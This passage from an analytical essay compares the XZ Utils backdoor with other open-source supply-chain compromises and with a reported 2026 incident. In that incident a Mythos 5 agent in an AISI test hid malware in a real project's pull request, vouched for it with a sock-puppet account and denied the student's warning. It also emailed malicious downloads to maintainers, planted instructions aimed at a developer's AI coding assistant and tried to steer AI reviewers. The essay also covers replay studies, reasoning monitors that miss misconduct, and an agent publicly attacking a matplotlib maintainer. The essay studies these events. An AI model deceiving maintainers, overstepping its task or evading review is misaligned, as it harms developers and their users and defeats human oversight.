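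Cox's claim is easier to defend if "serious" refers to what the attacker could have gained. The event-stream attacker could rob the richer customers of one app, while Tan might have gained administrative control of a great many servers. None of the earlier cases here involved someone who worked on a project for two years, became its maintainer and then planted a backdoor in a basic part of an operating system. XZ seems to be the first documented attack of that kind.

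### Stolen accounts, release systems and purchases

Most attackers steal a maintainer's rights rather than earn them, because stealing is much quicker. In six of the 12 incidents in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, the attacker had a maintainer's registry account. In the other six, the attacker had only a publishing token, a secret code that lets its holder release new versions.

Attackers can also use persuasion to steal credentials, as they did in the 2026 attack on the JavaScript library axios. They targeted one developer and tricked him into installing remote-control software, which stole his credentials. Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, found the trick believable because he himself often has to install meeting software in a hurry and clicks "yes" to everything. The attack required one careless decision from the developer,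 rather than the two years of continued trust that Tan needed from Collin.

Attackers can also take over the automated scripts that build and publish releases. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (November 2026) reported that attackers had abused such scripts to distribute malicious versions of two programs. These versions stole wallet keys and installed backdoors.

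The remaining option is to buy a project. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (Valsorda, 2025) gives the example of polyfill.io, which supplied JavaScript to other people's websites. The attacker bought its domain name and its GitHub organisation. Websites that had trusted the old owner kept loading code from the same address, so the buyer took over that trust without earning it.

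### The share that came through earned trust

Valsorda's survey is the most useful source for estimating how common Tan's method is. He collected all the open-source compromises of 2024 and 2025 that he could find, 18 in total, and recorded how each attacker first got in. He was unsure about three of them, and he counted one of those three, lottie-player, as a possible case under two headings.

| How the attacker first got in | Clear cases | Possible cases |
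|---|---|---|
| Phishing, by tricking a maintainer into giving up a login | 5 | 0 |
| GitHub scripts that gave outsiders' input too much power | 5 | 0 |
| Stolen or exposed long-lived tokens | 2 | 3 |
| An owner or maintainer handing over control | 2 | 1 |
| Re-registering an expired domain or abandoned username | 1 | 0 |

The two clear handovers are XZ Utils and polyfill.io. The polyfill.io attacker paid for control, so XZ is the only clear case of earned trust among the 18, or about 6 per cent. If lottie-player turned out to be another, the share would be 11 per cent. With so few cases, chance could have a large effect on these figures. If the 18 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 6 per cent figure would run from about 0.1 to 27 per cent.

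The second row of the table also shows how little trust some attackers need. GitHub lets a project run scripts with powerful rights whenever somebody opens a pull request. If a script handles the request's contents unsafely, a stranger can run commands with those rights before any maintainer has looked at the pull request.

One important entry moved to that row after publication. In 2025, attackers tampered with tj-actions/changed-files, a tool that more than 23,000 code repositories used. Valsorda first believed that someone had handed the attackers control, but in April 2026 he corrected the cause to an unsafe script. His list therefore has no confirmed case from 2025 in which the attacker earned trust first, and it does not cover 2026. The closest case from 2026 is an AI agent's attempt to backdoor a real project during a test. The agent used a sock puppet but spent only 34 hours on the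 attempt, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

A larger dataset does not show how common such attempts are. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (Niloy, 2026) sorts 999 incidents into five technical categories, such as packages with misleadingly similar names, but has no category for contributors who earned trust. Each category holds between 18.5 and 22.4 per cent of the incidents. That even split is useful for testing a classifier but unlikely to match how often each type of attack happens.

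The share of attacks made through earned trust also depends on what one counts. Valsorda left out packages that were malicious from the start. Niloy cites a total of more than 1.2 million malicious packages across the main registries, and attacks through earned trust would be a tiny fraction of that total. Counting by package would also lower the share, because a single worm can infect many packages but is one entry in Valsorda's list.

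### Attacks that nobody has found

These figures leave out undiscovered attacks, which may well differ from the known ones. When an attacker publishes a release from a stolen account, the real owner may notice it. Tan published from his own account, so there was no other owner who could have noticed the release and reported it.

Suppose people discover a fraction p of the attacks that rely on earned trust and a fraction q of all others. With 1 known attack of the first kind and 17 others, the true share would be about:

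(1/p) ÷ (1/p + 17/q)

If people find both kinds of attack at the same rate, the share that relies on earned trust stays at 6 per cent. If they find 90 per cent of the other attacks but only 20 per cent of those that rely on earned trust, the share rises to 21 per cent. If they find only 5 per cent of those that rely on earned trust, it rises to about half. Nobody knows the real detection rates.

Some account thieves are also patient, which makes account theft more like gaining control through contribution. Kovacs (2026) reported in October, in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, that somebody had used a developer's GitHub account to replace a program's release files. Researchers traced the account's compromise to March.

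At the 2025 government summit, one participant told Hamer and colleagues that people are still good at noticing disguised code, even if they struggle to work out what it does. Known cases may therefore lean towards attackers who, like Tan and right9ctrl, hid encrypted material in a project. A trusted contributor who left one ordinary-looking mistake in the code might appear only in a list of fixed bugs, and someone who has earned trust and is still waiting to use it would not appear anywhere.

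Overcounting is also possible. After March 2024, maintainers had good reason to reinterpret old arguments as attacks, and counting F-Droid on Steiner's suspicion alone would exaggerate the share. A systematic search for accounts that behaved like Tan's would help reduce both kinds of error, but *Beneath the Mask* (2025) found that nobody had yet tried to automate one across other projects.

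## AI agents that contribute code and pressure maintainers

In July 2026 an AI agent offered an open-source project a bug fix with malware hidden in it, then used a second account to vouch for the change. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. This one ran on Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that the AI company Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running it in an exercise unrelated to the project.

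### The pull request to myNetwork

AISI had given the agent a simulated company network and told it to find protected data there. The agent first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a repository whose name matched the exercise's theme and a developer whose email domain also appeared in the simulated network's records. Because of these coincidences, the agent planned to put malware into the developer's software, wait for a machine in the exercise to install it, and take over that machine. Neither the developer nor the software had any link to AISI.

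The project was myNetwork, whose maintainer used the name ancaferro, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent's pull request contained a working bug fix and a hidden program that would have installed more malware. The agent also tried to keep the hidden program from running where automated checks might notice it.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned on the project's public page that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, altered the code and said the earlier version was left over from private testing. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of its replies, "I don't think your warning is fair". The agent then used a second account to pose as a myNetwork user, saying it had done its own review and thought the update would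 help.

Demir did not know he was arguing with software. He told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion after reading the replies from both accounts. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with Claude's help, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

At the same time, the agent emailed malicious downloads to ancaferro and another developer in an attempt to get GitHub credentials and merge the change itself. It also hid instructions in a problem report on another of ancaferro's projects, aimed at the developer's AI coding assistant. Such an assistant works with permissions its owner has given it, so a stranger who can steer it with text has some authority over the owner's code without persuading any person.

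### Conditions and counts

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

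Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because, as The Hacker News points out, AISI has not shown that it tested both under matching conditions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and login details that later agents found and used.

AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure how much the models could do. Its instructions didn't prohibit deceiving people, since AISI hadn't thought a prohibition was necessary for models trained to behave well.

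AISI also mistakenly gave some agents on the harder version of the exercise the prompt for the easier version. That prompt barred them from the network they needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with such a prompt, the model tried to attack the forbidden network. AISI also saw drastic methods in runs where agents had everything they needed for the intended solution, so an impossible task cannot be the whole explanation, though it may well push an agent towards such methods.

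The comparison with XZ Utils is also limited because AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated target, which made writing malware part of the task. Nobody has shown that an agent fixing ordinary bugs would start hiding malware in its fixes.

### How it compares with XZ Utils

| | XZ Utils | myNetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 29 months from first patch to discovery | 34 hours |
| Earned record | Two years of useful public work | None |
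| Sock puppets | Several probable ones, on the mailing list and at Debian | One in the discussion, with other fake identities elsewhere |
| Cover work | Real maintenance, then plausible test files | One working bug fix |
| Rights gained | Commit access and control of releases | None |
| Reach | Several distributions' development versions, and potentially many servers | The project's developers and anyone who downloaded its installers |
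| Outcome | The code shipped for about a month before Freund found it | The maintainer refused the code |

Tan's campaign lasted about 600 times as long. The difference in reach was probably much greater, though nobody has measured it. According to a Mythos 5 response that AISI's researchers later quoted, each of myNetwork's release files had been downloaded two or three times, so even a successful attack would have reached very few people.

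The agent had not built up any trust, so the incident is evidence only about the part of the XZ case in which a stranger tries to persuade a maintainer. It looks more like the April 2024 emails to JavaScript projects, whose senders had also done little work for those projects. The agent offered a useful fix, but a single fix from a new account gave ancaferro little reason to ignore a specific warning.

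Demir could read the malicious code because it was in a public pull request. If the agent had built up a record and gained control of releases, as Tan did, it could have put the code in the finished installers and kept it out of the repository. According to Red Sky Alliance, Demir had the chance to catch the code only because GitHub holds back automated checks on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them. This account is secondhand, and "only" seems too strong, but a rule for newcomers certainly offers less protection against an established contributor.

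The incident provides better evidence about sock puppets than the XZ case does. It is uncertain who ran the accounts that complained to Collin in 2022 and what effect they had. In this incident, AISI's records show that the agent ran both accounts, and Demir has described their effect on him. He had correctly identified malware, but two confident strangers made him wonder whether he was right. He had the skill and time to test the code again, which a tired maintainer might not have.

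### AISI's replay of the incident

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. During the incident, the model had called them "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools and no internet connection.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software running the agent periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. They ran each model 225 times, 25 at each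 of nine levels of added information.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run, either by preparing another attack or by carrying one out. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

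Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would do harm, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

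A safety test consisting only of questions would therefore have made Mythos 5 look safer than it was. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good behaviour may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks, though they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

They also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's responses, was that the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers keep such a file. In 12 per cent, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its environment was fake, although it was 2026. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning",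 meaning that the model seems more likely to reach a conclusion if it helps finish the task.

That is a reasonable reading of errors that all go in the same direction, but it depends on what the model wrote about itself. Nobody can directly check whether that account describes the process that produced the model's actions.

### A hundred simulated attacks

The replay covered only one incident, so AISI also wrote 100 varied scenarios in which a model works on a cybersecurity exercise with a stated target. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the environment. The researchers recorded how far each of eight models went towards attacking somebody outside the exercise, from looking into a third party to trying to deliver malicious code.

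| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason stated when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
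| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column is as informative as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it found no workable way to, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. The 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 is also probably too low, because its long outputs reached the length limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

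These percentages are not estimates of how often agents will attack maintainers in ordinary use, because the scenarios put each model in a cybersecurity exercise after repeated failure, where one would expect misbehavior. But the results show that the July incident was not a fluke for Mythos 5, and that models from another company sometimes behave the same way.

The results also depend on whether a model suspected that the situation was artificial. A model may attack more freely than it would in a real situation if it thinks no real people are involved, which would make its score too high, or it may hold back if it suspects a test of its good behaviour, which would make its score too low.

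In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were made up. AISI had already tested this model before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported a higher rate of such attacks than for OpenAI's two earlier models. The increase is real within the simulation, but the 32 per cent rate is hard to translate into behaviour on the open internet. The attacks still went beyond the limits of the task, even in a simulation.

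Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5 did, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs, so suspicion of a test probably did little to restrain it.

### Anthropic's own analysis

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's follow-up, confirms the nine runs out of 43 and the permissive conditions. XenoSpectrum's account of the assessment describes the eight runs without the pull request. In six of the eight, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer it was running on. In five of the eight, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions that would influence the review.

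Anthropic rated the July case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a different exercise. It considered the July conduct a somewhat smaller departure from the task because the model had tried permitted methods first.

The two organisations differ over why the newer models behave better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were only being cautious because they recognised a test. Anthropic has an interest in crediting its training, but it also has the training records, which AISI lacks. In a September 2026 assessment of separate incidents, Anthropic had searched those records for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause, though it did find that such reasoning had become less common across its released models over time. The newer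 models were both trained differently and more suspicious of being tested, so the two explanations cannot be separated using their low scores. AISI has given the records of the July incident to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for further review.

### How often people accept code from agents

An agent aiming for a position like Tan's would have to get a lot of ordinary work accepted first. Agents already submit a lot of such work. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests in two months.

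*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) compared five agents and found average acceptance rates from 45 per cent for GitHub's Copilot to 83 per cent for Codex. Maintainers accepted documentation, build settings and similar upkeep more readily than new features or bug fixes, and accepted 92 per cent of Codex's documentation changes. Tan also did much documentation, translation and build work. These contributions helped make him a familiar name, and they are among the easiest for an agent to supply.

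*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports that 78.9 per cent of 199,343 pull requests from human contributors were merged, all of them changing the files that describe servers and networks. That figure comes from different projects and a particular kind of code, so it does not show that Codex does better than people. Comparisons within the same projects suggest that agents do worse. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, and a comparison in which developers had fewer pull requests merged when they used Claude Code than when they worked without it on the same projects.

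*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) traces the difference between agents' and people's pull requests to the approval stage. In the same repositories, someone other than the author approved 35 per cent of agents' pull requests and 53 per cent of people's. Projects then merged 95 per cent of the approved requests from agents and 96 per cent of those from people. Tan's early patches also needed someone else's approval before they were merged.

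These rates overstate how much maintainers trust agents that nobody knows. Many of the pull requests come from developers who run an agent on a project where they already work, so the reviewer is trusting the developer. People also improve the code before it is merged. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 projects and found that 45.1 per cent of the merged ones had needed additional changes. Some of the evidence is also dated, because one sample in *Merged, Not Measured* covers January to June 2025 and agents have become much more capable since then.

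### How closely people look

Many changes from agents enter a project with no record that a person read them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61 per cent. Most of the rest had reviews only from other agents. The study counted 5,350 pull requests, or 16 per cent, that a person helped review. The true share is higher, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything.

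Projects seem to choose which changes they review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. These projects merged 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes unreviewed, 41 per cent of their clean-ups of existing code and 69 per cent of their tests. For people's work, the unreviewed share was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type of change.

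Tan and the event-stream attacker both hid malicious code in what looked like test files, so skipping review of tests risks more than a failed test. When a project reviews changes according to how risky they look, attackers have a reason to make dangerous changes look harmless. At least in these projects, tests submitted by agents are now the changes most likely to be merged unread.

Some evidence also points to closer review. The same study found that the share of projects merging all their agents' work without review fell steadily over the period. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests generally draw more comments and still merge faster, though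 the differences are negligible. Together, these findings suggest that many changes get no visible review, while those that people do review get slightly more attention than usual.

AI reviewers are unlikely to fill the gap by themselves. Chowdhury and Ferdous found that projects merged 45 per cent of agents' pull requests when only AI tools had commented on them and 68 per cent when only people had. Contributors also abandoned more of the pull requests that only AI tools had commented on, and the comments were often of little use, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI tools are stricter. An AI reviewer also reads text that the contributor wrote, which Mythos 5 tried to exploit in five of the runs Anthropic examined.

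*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes policies that some projects have adopted in response. They generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it, involve a person and accept responsibility for the result. Adopting such a policy is associated with more disclosure and more extensive review. These policies do nothing about an agent that poses as a human user of the software, as happened at myNetwork. Such agents probably also distort the research on agents, because a study that identifies them by their accounts will count a well-disguised one as a person.

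### Agents and reputations

There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent building a record of contributions over months, gaining rights over a project and then abusing them. In the closest published cases, agents tried to get around the need for such a record.

One incident began when a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, rejected a pull request from MJ Rathbun, an autonomous agent built with OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer. In a summary of its research on misbehaving agents, Anthropic describes this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. The incident happened in a real project, so AISI's test conditions cannot explain it.

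*ARMS* (2025), a proposal for scoring the reputation of open-source contributors, classes both the matplotlib case and XZ Utils as "reputation spoofing". The label fits Tan well, since he did real work to earn trust that he meant to betray. The matplotlib agent is a poor fit because it had little reputation to spoof and attacked someone else's, much as Kumar attacked Collin's in 2022. *ARMS* concludes that a project should have evidence about both an agent and its operator before trusting the agent, which holds whether or not the label fits.

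A scoring system would struggle with a patient agent for the same reason Collin did. If accepted patches raise a contributor's score, an attacker can earn a high score by submitting useful patches. *ARMS* acknowledges that slow trust-building can be part of an attack.

### Whether agents make Tan's method cheaper

Cox estimated that two years of a competent engineer's time would cost under a million dollars. An agent would cut much of that cost, though nobody has published a figure for running one this way. It could also work on many projects at once, which matters more than the savings.

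In the invented chain of probabilities from earlier, an attacker who gives up after six months has a 1.2 per cent chance of success. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.988¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With a hundred attempts, it is about 70 per cent.

But attempts by copies of one model are not independent. The copies share writing and coding habits, and perhaps the same payload, so exposing one could lead investigators to the rest. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of being exposed. The chance that at least one is exposed is 18 per cent with ten attempts and 87 per cent with a hundred. An operator running a hundred identities would have to keep them different enough that investigators who found one could not use it to find the others.

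Speed gives an agent only limited help in gaining commit access. An agent can write a patch in minutes, but a maintainer still has to find time to review it. Tan waited about fourteen months for commit access while doing work that Collin valued, and an agent that produced ten times as many patches might only have annoyed Collin. *Plausible Is Not Enough* notes that practitioners already worry about how much easier it has become to generate contributions than to review them.

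Agents may also make a contributor's help less valuable. Tan's position depended on a shortage of people able and willing to help Collin. A maintainer in Collin's position today could use his own agent to answer bug reports and check translations, and would need a stranger's help less. If useful patches take little effort to produce, they also become weaker evidence that the contributor cares about the project. Overworked volunteers may still welcome the help, though, and projects with a single tired maintainer are probably the least likely to adopt new tools.

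### Logs, operators and short-lived identities

AISI could reconstruct the attack in detail because it had every command the agent ran and much of its written reasoning. No comparable record exists for Tan, so people still argue about the time zones on his commits. Operators can also switch an agent off, as AISI did within an hour of its alert.

Both advantages depend on an operator who is watching. AISI had complete records throughout those three days, but nobody was reading them during the runs, and the alert came from general network monitoring. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it has since tightened internet access, added monitoring while tests run and changed how it designs them. A hostile operator would also have the logs but would keep them private, so someone repeating Tan's plan with agents would leave outsiders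 about as much evidence as Tan did.

Automatic monitoring of an agent's reasoning may be unreliable even when the operator is honest. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents. The model had written that its actions were acceptable, so the monitor would have had little basis for flagging them.

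AI agents could sustain a two-year campaign by using the same account in turn, even though an agent's identity normally ends with its task. In the July incident, an agent left instructions and accounts on GitHub, and later agents working on the same exercise picked them up, with no memory of the earlier run. To outsiders, an account shared this way looks like one contributor with a growing history. The sharing lasted only a few days and built no trust, but the same arrangement could keep an account going for as long as someone kept starting new agents. An operator could do this more simply by giving each new agent the password and a file of notes.

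### Whether anyone has to mean harm

Whoever ran the Jia Tan account intended to plant a backdoor, at least by early 2024, whereas nobody at AISI or Anthropic intended the attack on myNetwork. AISI attributes the agent's deception to its continued pursuit of a difficult goal. It is uncertain how far the model took its targets for real people, as the technical report states in a passage that Willison quotes on his blog. Later experiments complicate the question because Mythos 5 attacked even when it could say that a real person would suffer.

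The agent's motive makes no difference to the people who would have installed myNetwork. If the pull request had been merged, the agent's code would have run on their machines whether the agent meant them harm, believed they weren't real, or had no real motive. Effective authority depends on what a party can bring about, regardless of intent. The matplotlib case involved no malware, only an ordinary change that the maintainer did not want, and he was still publicly attacked.

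Intent matters much more for the slow part of Tan's method, because somebody has to hold on to a purpose through two years of honest work to make one dishonest release. An agent in a security exercise has a purpose only for as long as the exercise lasts. For now, the most likely source of a lasting purpose is a person or organisation using agents as labour, in which case the hostile intent is human and the agents only reduce the effort needed to act on it.

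A project could also become vulnerable without anyone planning an attack. Suppose a maintainer lets an agent handle routine fixes, finds it reliable, and after a year allows it to publish releases. The agent has earned this trust honestly, and it now holds the rights that Tan spent at least fourteen months acquiring. If it then meets a task it cannot finish by permitted means, it could misuse those rights without having to persuade anyone. AISI's results give some reason to worry about what certain models would do at that point, but every scenario was a cybersecurity challenge, so the results may be a poor guide to how agents behave when maintaining a library.
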